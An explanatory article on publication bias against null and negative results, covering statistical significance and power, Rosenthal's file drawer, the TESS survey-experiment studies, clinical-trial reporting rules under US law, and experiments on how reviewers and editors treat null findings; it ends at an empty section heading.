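# Publication Bias Against Null and Negative Results

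## What publication bias is and how it was first described

Publication bias is the tendency for studies to be published more often when researchers find the effect they were looking for than when they do not. Suppose twenty research teams independently test whether a memory drill raises students' exam scores, and the drill is useless. Nineteen teams see no clear difference between students who did the drill and those who did not. In the twentieth team's study, the drilled students do noticeably better because of how students happened to be assigned to groups. That team publishes its result, while the other nineteen move on without publishing. Anyone who later looks up the drill finds only the favourable study.

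Nobody has cheated, and the paper may describe its own experiment accurately, but readers cannot see the other nineteen studies. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) defines publication bias as occurring when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. By that definition, a journal that rejects nine papers out of ten has no publication bias if its editors ignore the findings when they choose. The literature can be badly biased even when a journal prints almost everything, if authors send it only their successes.

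### Positive, null and negative results

A positive result supports the hypothesis a study set out to test, or shows that the method being tested does better than its comparison. A null result is one in which the researchers did not detect the effect they had predicted. "Negative result" is a broader term that covers null results, results that go against the hypothesis, and methods that did not work as their inventors hoped. A trial in which a drug makes no detectable difference and a trial in which the drug harms patients both count as negative, though a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them.

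Researchers in many fields use a statistical test to decide which label a study gets. Suppose one of the twenty teams tests 100 students, 50 with the drill and 50 without. Individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10 points, and the drilled group averages 4 points higher. This 4-point difference is the effect size, which researchers often express in standard deviations, in this case 0.4. Any two groups of 50 will differ somewhat by chance, so the team calculates how often a useless drill would produce a gap of at least 4 points in either direction. That probability is the p-value, here about 0.046, or 4.6%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is just significant. If the gap had been 3 points, the p-value would have been about 0.13, and the team would have had a null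 result from very similar scores.

The story has twenty teams because a test at the same 5% threshold gives a false alarm, or Type I error, one time in twenty when there is no effect to find. Twenty tests of a useless drill therefore produce one significant result on average, and at least one about 64% of the time.

The opposite mistake, missing a real effect, is called a Type II error. How often it happens depends on statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the drill truly added 4 points, a study of 100 students would have a power of about 52%, so nearly half of such studies would produce a null result. With 400 students, the power would rise to about 98%. If the drill truly added 2 points, a study of 100 students would detect the effect about 17% of the time.

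Researchers combine studies partly because individual studies often have low power. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies of one question, and it can give a fairly precise answer even when each study is too small to settle the question. Schonemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, call the procedure sound as long as its assumptions roughly hold, above all that the studies are a fair sample. Suppose the drill's true benefit is 2 points and every team uses 100 students. A team then has to observe a gap of almost 4 points to reach significance. If the sample is unfair because only the significant, favourable studies are published, the published average is about 5 points, two and a half times the true benefit. Adding more studies of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

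### Informative and inconclusive nulls

A null result does not by itself establish that an effect is absent. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the p-value cannot measure how likely it is that there is no effect, because it is calculated on the assumption that there is none. A high p-value means only that the data are unsurprising if there is no effect, and the same data may be equally unsurprising if there is one.

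Altman and Bland's note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, a drug called octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators' planning calculation suggested that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that number, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference even if one treatment was better by the margin the investigators considered worthwhile. Two identical treatments would have produced a significant difference about as often, so a null result carried almost no information about whether the treatments were identical or differed by that margin. Altman and Bland also cite an earlier review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, in which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between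 treatments. They objected to calling such trials "negative".

A null result is informative only if the researcher decided beforehand on the smallest effect worth caring about and collected enough data to rule out effects of that size. Halsey gives an invented example comparing the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting. The biologist decides in advance that any difference under 10 beats a minute is meaningless, then runs an equivalence test, which uses two separate tests, one for each direction, to check whether the data exclude a difference of more than 10 beats. In one version of the example, the p-values are 0.003 and 0.01. Both are significant, so the biologist may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In the other version, they are 0.003 and 0.437, so the data rule out a large difference in only one direction and the biologist has to collect more. Many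 researchers would instead look at the ordinary test, see a p-value of 0.245 and announce that there was no difference, which Halsey regards as a spurious claim.

Repeating an inconclusive study does not necessarily help. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise large replication projects that counted a replication as successful when both it and the original study had non-significant results. Two studies can always meet that criterion if both are small enough.

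Many null results would teach a reader little if read alone, which complicates the complaint that they go unpublished. They still matter to anyone doing a meta-analysis, because even an inconclusive study contains an estimate of the effect. Leaving out the low estimates while keeping the high ones pushed the drill's published average from 2 points to 5.

### From Bacon to Sterling

Scholars noticed selective reporting long before anyone measured it. Scargle repeats a story about Diagoras of Melos, an ancient Greek sceptic. Sailors who had survived shipwreck hung portraits of themselves in a temple on Samothrace to thank the gods, and someone showed these to Diagoras as proof of divine help. He asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, follow the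 idea through the seventeenth century, when Francis Bacon wrote that affirmatives move the human mind more than negatives do. The chemist Robert Boyle complained in the same century that modest men held back good experiments because they had not yet worked out a system to go with them.

In 1956, the American psychiatrist Seymour Kety described publication bias in its modern form. A new therapy, he said, attracts a cluster of quick, exciting positive reports, while researchers blame negative results on some error and do not publish them. Eventually somebody does publish one, and he thought negative results then become fashionable too.

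Kety was describing what he had seen, but in 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling counted the results published in four psychology journals. Of the 294 articles that used significance tests, 286 (97%) reported a result that was significant at the 5% level, and only eight reported one that was not.

That proportion is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists had tried. Even if all their hypotheses had been correct, their studies would have needed an average power of about 97%, roughly what the drill experiment achieves with 400 students and a benefit of 4 points. If some of the hypotheses were wrong, the required power would be higher still. Sterling suggested that because failures go unpublished, other investigators may unknowingly repeat the same test until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. The twenty teams could produce the same result by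 running their tests years apart. In the worst case, he wrote, much of a field's literature could consist of Type I errors.

Sterling's count showed that null results were scarce in four journals, but not what had happened to them. Editors might have rejected them, authors might never have submitted them, or authors might have run several tests and written up the one that worked. Decades later, Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995) observed in *Publication Decisions Revisited* that this selection gives a journal's reader a different risk of error from the investigator's. If twenty teams test an effect that does not exist and only the one significant result is published, each team ran a 5% risk of a false positive, but the published result is certain to be one.

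### Rosenthal's file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the lasting term "file drawer problem". In 1978, he and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of how people's expectations influence the behaviour of others, and doubted that file drawers could be "crammed" with enough unpublished studies to undo their conclusion. Rosenthal introduced the term a year later in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). He noted that nobody can tell how many studies of a given question researchers have carried out but never reported. In what he called the extreme view, the journals hold the 5% of studies that are Type I errors, and the file drawers "back at the lab" hold the 95% that came out non-significant.

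If a field studies only effects that do not exist, one study in twenty will still be significant by chance. Schonemann and Scargle relate an earlier critic's calculation that, for 345 published studies all to be false positives, researchers would have had to run 6,900 and leave 6,555 unpublished. Scargle worked out what a meta-analyst would see if only the 50 most favourable of 1,000 studies of a non-existent effect were published. Combining those 50 by a standard method gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which an honest analyst who could not see the unpublished studies would take as overwhelming proof that the effect exists.

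Rosenthal offered this scenario as a limiting case. It requires every hypothesis in the field to be false and researchers to run nineteen failed studies for each success. If some of the effects are real, the file drawers would also contain studies that missed them, because underpowered studies of real effects often produce null results. Rosenthal did not think reviewers had to assume the worst. He proposed a formula for how many filed null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion, though later statisticians disputed it.

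### Where a result can be lost or changed

Scargle listed fourteen steps between the start of a study and its use by a meta-analyst, each involving a human decision that the result may sway. For example, the researchers must carry the study through to its planned stopping point, the author must still want to publish after the editor has accepted the paper, and the institution must agree to pay the journal's page charges. Even after the paper appears, someone searching the literature has to find it. The image of the drawer, by contrast, suggests a single moment at which a researcher puts a finished study away.

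Mild preferences for positive results compound over the steps to publication. If a null result were 80% as likely as a positive one to get past each of four steps, it would be about 41% as likely to get past all four.

Six points of loss or change matter most, and researchers study them in different ways.

| Stage | What happens to the result | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | The team stops before the study is complete | Follow projects from funding or ethics approval and record their fate |
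| Not written up | The team analyses the data but writes no paper | The same follow-ups, with questions about the reasons |
| Not submitted | A draft or conference abstract exists, but no journal receives a paper | Check which conference abstracts later became full papers |
| Rejected | Referees or editors turn the paper down | Send referees manuscripts that differ only in their results |
| Rewritten | The paper appears with a different main outcome, or presents a null as a success | Compare the paper with the original protocol or with data held by a regulator |
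| Left uncited | The paper appears, and later authors pass over it | Compare citations to positive and negative papers on one question |

Dickersin and Chalmers cover most of these methods in their history, and they think the most direct evidence of publication bias in medicine comes from following a group of studies from their beginnings. The method also works outside medicine. Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton asked psychologists what had become of projects that had passed ethics review. Such follow-ups can count studies that were never published, which a survey of journals like Sterling's cannot do. But they need a list of studies compiled before the results were known, which many fields don't keep.

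Rewriting differs from the other five because the study stays visible while the result changes. Uri Simonsohn (2016), on the blog Data Colada, distinguishes the file drawer, where researchers leave whole studies unreported, from p-hacking, where they try several analyses of the same study and leave out those that did not reach significance. Producing a false positive takes much less work with p-hacking, since a researcher with one dataset and enough ways to analyse it does not need nineteen failed experiments first. P-hacking also leaves no unpublished study behind, so a field could publish every experiment it ran and still report too many positive results. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, are meant to address both problems.

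## Results that authors never write up or submit

Social scientists in the United States have one of the rare lists of studies that predate the results, in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the National Science Foundation. TESS pays for survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen respondents different wording or images and compare their answers. Researchers compete for funding with proposals that other scholars review, and TESS archives the experiments it runs whether or not a paper follows.

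In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced what happened to the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012.

### The fate of 221 survey experiments

The archive held 249 experiments from those years. Political scientists had led 113 of them, psychologists 60 and sociologists 36. Franco and colleagues searched for papers on each experiment and read every manuscript they found to check that it used the TESS data. They found no paper for more than 100 experiments, so they emailed the researchers to request a paper or a short summary of the findings for a meta-analysis. The email, which they reproduced in a later talk, did not mention publication bias. They excluded seven experiments that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose fate or results they could not establish, which left 221.

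They called a result strong if the statistical tests supported all or most of the study's hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed if it fell in between. One experiment they coded as null tested whether people find a factual claim more persuasive when it comes as testimony, and testimony typically made little difference. They relied on the researchers' own account of the findings and did not reanalyse any data. They reasoned that what an author believes about a result determines whether she writes a paper and how she presents it to editors.

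| What happened | Null (48 studies) | Mixed (82) | Strong (91) | All (221) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) | 45 (20%) |
| Written up but not published | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) | 70 (32%) |
| Published outside the top journals | 5 (10%) | 31 (38%) | 35 (38%) | 71 (32%) |
| Published in a top journal | 5 (10%) | 9 (11%) | 21 (23%) | 35 (16%) |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null results, a gap of about 40 percentage points. They wrote papers on 96% of the strong results and 35% of the nulls, a gap of about 60 points. They at least drafted papers on 88% of the mixed results, close to the rate for strong results.

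Journals published 106 TESS papers, ten of which (9%) reported null results, but 22% of all the TESS experiments that researchers ran had produced null results. Sterling counted only published papers, so he could not tell whether null results were rare because researchers had left them unpublished or because they had chosen their hypotheses well.

Franco and colleagues also addressed the objection that studies go unpublished because they are worse. Earlier researchers had compared journal articles with dissertations and conference papers, which may differ in quality as well as in results. Every TESS study had passed peer review as a proposal, and the programme had accepted only about 23% of proposals since 2010. One survey firm had collected nearly all the data. TESS also requires enough respondents for adequate statistical power, so most of its null results should be more informative than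 those of the undersized trials that Altman and Bland complained about.

### How much of the gap opens before submission

The counts in the table suggest that most of the gap opens before any journal sees a manuscript. Researchers wrote up 17 of the 48 null results and 87 of the 91 strong results. Journals then published 10 of the 17 papers with null results (59%) and 56 of the 87 with strong results (64%).

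If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still published 59% of the papers, about 56% of the null results would have appeared. The gap would then have shrunk from 41 points to about 5, so on this calculation the decision not to write accounts for 87% of it. If researchers had instead written up only the null results they did, but journals had published 64% of those papers, the gap would have narrowed by only 2 points, which puts the share due to not writing at 95%. The share of the gap that arises before submission could be higher still, because Franco and colleagues counted a study as written up if its authors had prepared a conference paper, and some of those papers may never have gone to a journal.

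Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between results and publication among the studies that authors had written up, but the sample was small. If journals had rejected three more of the 17 papers on null results, the publication rate would have been 41%, well below the 64% for strong results. The 17 are also unlikely to be typical. If researchers wrote up the null results that they thought had the best chance of publication, the journals' response to those papers is weak evidence of how they would have treated the other 31. Authors may also hold back null results because they expect editors to reject them, so editors can contribute to the file drawer without rejecting any. Experiments in which referees judge manuscripts that differ only in their results avoid this problem.

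### Why the authors stopped

Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found a null result and written no paper. Fifteen said they had abandoned the project because they thought null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the result interesting. One blamed "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine others had given the study lower priority and turned to other work, though one of them still thought it might lead to a paper.

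The remaining two had TESS experiments that did not support their hypotheses, but they later found support in smaller convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, and published those findings. The literature therefore gained positive results on the same questions, while the larger, nationally representative experiments remained unpublished.

These reasons call for different remedies. A journal that promised to consider null results might persuade someone who expects rejection to submit, but it would do little for someone who has lost interest. Franco and colleagues suggested high-status outlets for null results and penalties from funders for grantees who never write up their findings.

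### How far the TESS findings generalise

Survey experiments are a small part of social science, and TESS's are unusually good. Franco and colleagues argued that publication bias is probably no milder elsewhere, because researchers who have won a competitive grant for an expensive sample have more reason to write up a null result than researchers who quickly analysed a public dataset. The argument is plausible, but the study does not test it, because TESS funded every experiment in the sample.

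Some results may also have been recorded wrongly. When no paper existed, Franco and colleagues relied on an email or the description on the TESS website, and researchers who had given up on a study may have remembered it as a clearer failure than it was. The gap remained when they assumed unrealistically high rates of such errors, and when they adjusted for the researchers' publication records, their disciplines and the year of the study. For some experiments from 2012, researchers had little more than a year to produce a paper before the count closed in January 2014. Six of the excluded experiments had never become a paper and had unknown results.

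Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the earlier study for a later period and addressed some of these gaps. Druckman had helped to run TESS. The team surveyed everyone who had applied between October 2012 and January 2018, including applicants whom TESS had turned down, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. They also separated papers that were written but never submitted from papers that journals had rejected, which the earlier study could not do.

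Among the 107 funded experiments, researchers had never written up 28% of the non-significant results, and had written up but never submitted another 15%. The figures for significant results were 8% and zero. Journals published 82% of the submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without, so nearly all of the 30-point gap in overall publication rates arose before submission.

Of the applicants TESS turned down, 268 analysed data anyway, mostly from cheap online samples. They never wrote up 41% of their non-significant results, compared with 28% for the funded group. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction Franco and colleagues predicted. However, the gap in publication rates between significant and non-significant results was smaller among the rejected applicants, at 21 percentage points, partly because their significant results were also published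 less often.

The 2025 journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, concluded that researchers' tendency to leave insignificant results unwritten had become substantially weaker than in the previous decade, and suggested that scholars had come to value null results more. It mainly compared the 65% of null results that went unwritten in the first study with the 28% in the second. However, the second study asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance, so it had no mixed category. If Franco and colleagues had counted all their mixed results as null, 32% would have gone unwritten, not 65%. Many of those mixed studies probably did support their main hypothesis, so some improvement is likely, but it may be a good deal smaller than the drop from 65% to 28%.

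### What researchers report about their own null results

TESS covers one method in a few disciplines. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed a much broader group of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It defined a null result as any outcome that did not confirm the desired hypothesis, including a new method that brought no significant improvement.

Of the respondents, 53% recalled a project that had produced mostly or only null results. Nearly all (98%) saw value in such results, and 85% thought it important to share them. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some way, for example with colleagues or at a conference, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

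*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, the part of Springer Nature's report on obstacles, covers 1,489 people who had null results and thought sharing them important but had not tried to. Respondents could name several concerns:

| Concern | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to send them to | 52% |
| Not having known that publishing them was possible | 37% |
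| Null results attract fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive to share them | 32% |
| Co-authors or the research group would object | 25% |
| Harm to one's career | 13% |
| Doubt that null results are useful | 4% |

Expected rejection was the reason that respondents to Springer Nature's survey gave most often, as it was in the emails to Franco and colleagues. Among respondents who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said that a journal had eventually accepted their most recent one, and 37% said that it had been rejected. It is hard to say whether these figures justify the pessimism, because Springer Nature did not ask how often papers with positive results are accepted or how many journals had considered each paper. One American physicist said that three journals rejected the group's null result before a fourth accepted it. Colleagues did not see the paper there, the physicist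 wrote, and kept describing the disproved idea as plausible but untested.

The survey is less likely to be representative than the TESS studies. Springer Nature recruited through its own mailing lists, websites and social media, offered a prize draw, and accepted only people who had already published and expected to publish again. The company acknowledged that people with strong feelings about null results may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the 98% and perhaps the 30%. It also sells publishing services and would gain from more submissions. The list of obstacles is probably more reliable than the percentages, since respondents had little reason to invent a worry about rejection.

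### Clinical trials and the legal duty to report

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many clinical trials (the companies, universities or hospitals responsible for them) to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, generally within a year of completing the trial. The requirement covers trials of drugs and medical devices with a link to the United States, except the earliest safety trials and feasibility studies of devices. Reviewers at the National Library of Medicine check the quality of each entry but cannot reject it because the results are uninteresting, so null results can become public without a journal editor's approval.

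Many sponsors still do not report their results. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the requirement had no results in the database, although their deadlines had passed (FDA, 2026). The agency did not say which years the figure covered. An article from the magazine Undark, republished by The Good Men Project, cites an analysis in which as many as 59% of the trials covered by the law missed the deadline. Both figures can be right, because trials whose results were posted late missed the deadline but are not in the FDA's count.

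Results are also posted late for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit. The sponsors had less reason than most to hide results, because their drugs had been approved.

The 29.6% measures how often results are missing, not whether unfavourable results go missing more often than good ones, which Scargle's definition of publication bias requires. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". In one notorious case, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed trial results indicating that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. But Till Bruckner, a transparency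 campaigner and researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, told Undark that trials also go unreported for more ordinary reasons. Companies drop products on commercial grounds, academics change laboratories before writing up, and some trials recruit too few patients to be worth much on their own. Unlike the TESS archive, a database with empty entries doesn't show how many of the missing results were null.

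The FDA has had the power to punish sponsors for years but has rarely come close to using it. It first sends a preliminary notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and a sponsor that does not act within 30 days may face fines of $10,000 a day, according to Undark. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* reported 232 preliminary notices in 13 years. As of July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed eight formal notices and no fines. One group of researchers who track late trials estimates that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines.

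On 30 March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 registered trials, reminding them of the law and asking them to comply voluntarily. Its staff had searched the database for trials that probably fell under the requirement, were more than a year past their main completion date and had no posted results. The agency told Undark that it chose automated emails because formal action requires a separate review of each case. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet cleared the library's quality checks.

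Nicholas DeVito, who helps run a public tracker of unreported trials, welcomed the emails but worried that they would be a one-off. Jennifer Miller of Yale wanted the agency to check whether the results actually appeared, and to fine sponsors where warranted. The FDA did not answer Undark's questions about whether it would repeat the exercise. That October, the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex for failing to report trial results, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

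## How editors and reviewers treat null results

Most of the TESS researchers who explained why they had abandoned a null result thought that no journal would take it. Testing that belief requires comparing papers that differ in their results but not in their quality. Some researchers have written the papers themselves and varied only the findings, while others have tracked real manuscripts submitted to journals. Reviewers in the experiments gave lower ratings to papers with unwelcome results, but journals seem to have accepted real submissions at similar rates regardless of their results.

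### Manuscripts that differ only in their results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) described what he believed was the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing. He recruited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for schoolwork. Critics at the time argued that rewards undermine a child's own interest in an activity, which behaviourists strongly denied.

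Mahoney wrote a short paper about a fictitious experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Every referee received the same introduction and methods. In the positive version, the results supported the behaviourists. For the negative version, he swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, so the same data supported the critics. Other referees received ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them as evidence for or against the behaviourists, and a last group received no results. He scored their ratings from 0 to 6. For the overall recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept.

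| Version | Reviews returned | Average methods rating | Average recommendation | Noticed an error in the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Negative results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated identical methods much lower when the results contradicted their own school of thought. One who read the version of the paper with negative results wrote that there were "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". Another, who read the version with positive results, wrote "I find little to criticize".

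Mahoney had introduced the error by accident, mistyping the number of children as eight, although the paper described dividing them into groups of three and the results table showed twelve. Three of the 12 referees who saw positive results noticed, compared with ten of the 14 who saw negative results. In the group that saw no results, 36% noticed, but without the results table they had only the groups of three to alert them. Their rate is therefore weak evidence that negative results made referees look harder, rather than positive results making them careless.

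Mahoney was testing whether scientists favour evidence for their own beliefs, so his negative version reported an effect in the direction his referees disliked rather than a null result. The mixed versions come closer to a null and fared worst, but they were also the only ones with a discussion section that referees could criticise. The groups were small, and referees agreed poorly even when they read the same version. Their agreement on the overall recommendation was 0.30 on an index where 1 is perfect, while they had predicted 0.72.

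In an experiment in 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues fabricated a report of a well-designed randomised trial in two versions, one with a positive main result and one in which the treatments did not differ. Two orthopaedic journals sent one version, chosen at random, to each of 238 reviewers, and 210 returned a review. Of the reviewers who received the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, against 80.0% of those who received the null version. Emerson and colleagues had planted errors in the report, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version. Reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although it was identical in both.

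Four in five reviewers recommended the null paper, but the 17-point gap between the two versions can grow when several reviewers have to agree. If an editor published only papers that two independent reviewers both recommended, the positive version would be published about 95% of the time and the null version 64%.

The preference may be weaker elsewhere. A later field experiment in psychology also found that reviewers preferred significant results, but "it's not a huge effect", according to Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results*, which noted that earlier experiments of this type generally found larger effects.

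Because reviewers were randomly assigned a version of the paper, these experiments can show that the result itself changed their opinions, but not what editors do with those opinions. Each experiment also used a single invented paper, and the 17-point gap between versions of an excellent trial might be larger or smaller for a mediocre one.

### The null result penalty in economics

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) used short descriptions of studies instead of full manuscripts, so that they could vary more features at once. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading economics institutions, and 480 took part. Each economist read four descriptions, loosely based on real research. In one, professors had given $8,000 scholarships to randomly chosen students from low-income families. Half of the economists read that the scholarships had raised the share of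 students completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, a statistically significant result. The other half read that the increase was 1.1 points, a null result. Both versions gave the same sample size and the same standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) of 2.9 points.

The economists surveyed thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published in a named journal, a reduction of about a quarter. They also rated null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower on quality and 0.33 lower on importance. Journal editors showed a similar penalty, but only about 35 of the respondents were editors, so the comparison is rough.

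Some penalty might be reasonable. An estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9 is compatible with a true benefit of up to about 6.8 points, more than the scholarship achieved in the successful version. Such a null is inconclusive by Halsey's standard, and an economist could fairly think it less useful than a clear success.

That argument does not apply to a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, in which 95 doctoral students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations lower, even though the studies were equally precise. Chopra and colleagues attribute part of the penalty to such errors in statistical reasoning. But some respondents may have used "precise" loosely, to mean that an estimate was large compared with its standard error.

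The way authors present uncertainty may matter too. When the descriptions gave p-values instead of standard errors, the economists rated the quality of null studies a further 0.34 standard deviations lower. The publication penalty also grew by 3.7 points, though that increase could be due to chance.

#### Do expert forecasts change the penalty?

A literature review by New Things Under the Sun offers two reasons why journals might prefer positive results. They may want surprising findings, and a null result can seem unsurprising in a field where people assume most hypotheses are false. Or they may distrust the field's methods and suspect the test when it fails to find an expected effect.

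Chopra and colleagues added expert forecasts to some of their study descriptions. If journals reward surprise, a null result should have a better chance of publication when experts had predicted a large effect. The economists who read the descriptions expected the opposite, and put the chance 6.3 percentage points lower than for a null result without a forecast. A forecast that correctly predicted a null result made no clear difference.

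Distrust of methods fits the pattern better, since readers are most likely to suspect a botched study when a null result is unexpected. But the economists did not rate studies with unexpected nulls significantly lower in quality than studies with other nulls. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderately lower rating.

The publication figures are also predictions of other people's decisions, made by the 3.4% of invited economists who responded. The ratings of quality and importance are better evidence of the respondents' own preferences.

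### What happened to real submissions

Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA* between 1996 and 1999. *JAMA* published 78 of the 383 with positive results (20.4%) and 51 of the 341 with negative results (15.0%). After adjustment for the trials' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive trials as for negative ones (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96).

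Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between *JAMA*'s acceptance rates for positive and negative trials. In his book *Bad Pharma*, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre described this as "no difference" and called journals apparently blameless. But the study's confidence interval is compatible with anything from a small preference for negative trials to nearly double the odds of acceptance for positive ones. If *JAMA* really accepted 20% of positive trials and 15% of negative ones, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

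Later evidence better supports Goldacre's reading. Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, examined 472 drug trials submitted to the *BMJ* and seven specialist journals from 2010 to 2012. They used past records, so editors could not have changed their behaviour in response to the study, as they could have in most earlier work. The journals published 20.9% of the positive trials and 20.5% of the negative ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.66.

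Six of the eight journals published a larger share of their negative trials than of their positive ones, while *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* published 68% of its positive trials and 42% of its negative ones. Some journals had received very few trials, so these differences may be noise. A meta-analysis of such follow-up studies by Song and colleagues found an overall odds ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.39.

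### How equal acceptance rates can hide a preference

Senn (2012), in *Misunderstanding publication bias*, argued that comparing acceptance rates for submitted manuscripts cannot show that editors are unbiased, however many manuscripts are included. Equal acceptance rates show equal treatment only if the positive and negative papers submitted are equally good. Authors who expect editors to be biased against negative results may submit only their best negative papers, as TESS researchers may have done.

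Senn, a statistician, used an invented journal to show that equal acceptance rates can hide editorial bias. The journal's editors prefer positive papers at every level of quality, and authors submit whenever they think they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance. On his curves, a positive study then needs a quality score of about 46 out of 100 to be worth submitting, and a negative study needs about 66. At those thresholds, the journal accepts both kinds at the same rate, although it demands about 20 more points from negative ones.

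Senn found support in a study by Lynch and colleagues of submissions to an orthopaedic journal, where positive papers were no more likely to be published but negative papers were of higher quality. There is little sign of such a difference in quality at *JAMA*. If the negative trials had been better on the characteristics Olson and colleagues measured, adjusting for those characteristics should have increased the advantage of the positive trials. Instead, the odds ratio fell from about 1.45, calculated from the published counts, to 1.30 after adjustment. In the study by van Lent and colleagues, adjustment hardly changed the estimate. The papers might still differ in quality in ways the investigators could not measure, and Senn doubted that anyone could fully separate the behaviour of authors from that of editors.

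### Submitted and published results at an economics journal

In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) analyzed individual test statistics instead of giving each paper a single label. They collected more than 20,000 statistics from the main tables of a sample of manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* between 2013 and 2018. The journal is well regarded in economics and accepts about 6% of submissions.

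The researchers mainly compared results just on either side of a significance threshold. Without selection, p-values of 0.049 should not be much more common than p-values of 0.051, so an excess on the significant side suggests that someone has selected for significant results. By comparing this excess in papers that were rejected and papers that advanced, the researchers could see whether each stage of review increased it.

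The researchers found that manuscripts already had a pile-up of estimates just past the significance thresholds when authors first submitted them. Editors rejected about a third of submissions without sending them to reviewers, and those papers had a larger pile-up at the 10% threshold than the papers that went out for review. Reviewers, by contrast, tended to favor papers with significant results. Near the 5% threshold, estimates were about 8 percentage points more likely to be significant in papers that reviewers strongly recommended than in papers they wanted to reject, although this difference was itself significant only at the 10% level. Overall, accepted and rejected papers had almost the same pile-up once the researchers adjusted for differences between papers and authors.

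About 59% of the rejected papers later appeared in other journals. Near the 5% threshold, significant estimates were more common in the papers that never appeared than in those that did. We would expect the opposite if null results had kept those papers from being published.

Brodeur and colleagues concluded that authors were more responsible than journals for the pile-up. They cautioned that authors usually submit to higher-ranked journals first, so earlier reviewers may already have influenced these manuscripts. They also noted that rounding in the published tables creates false pile-ups. When they corrected for it, nearly all of their formal tests for p-hacking in the submissions came out null.

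The method also cannot detect bias against clear null results. It compares p-values between roughly 0.02 and 0.10 around the 5% threshold, whereas the null result on scholarships that Chopra and colleagues described had a p-value of 0.73. Reviewers could treat p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 alike and still reject every paper with no result close to significance. The two economics studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

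### How responsibility divides between authors and journals

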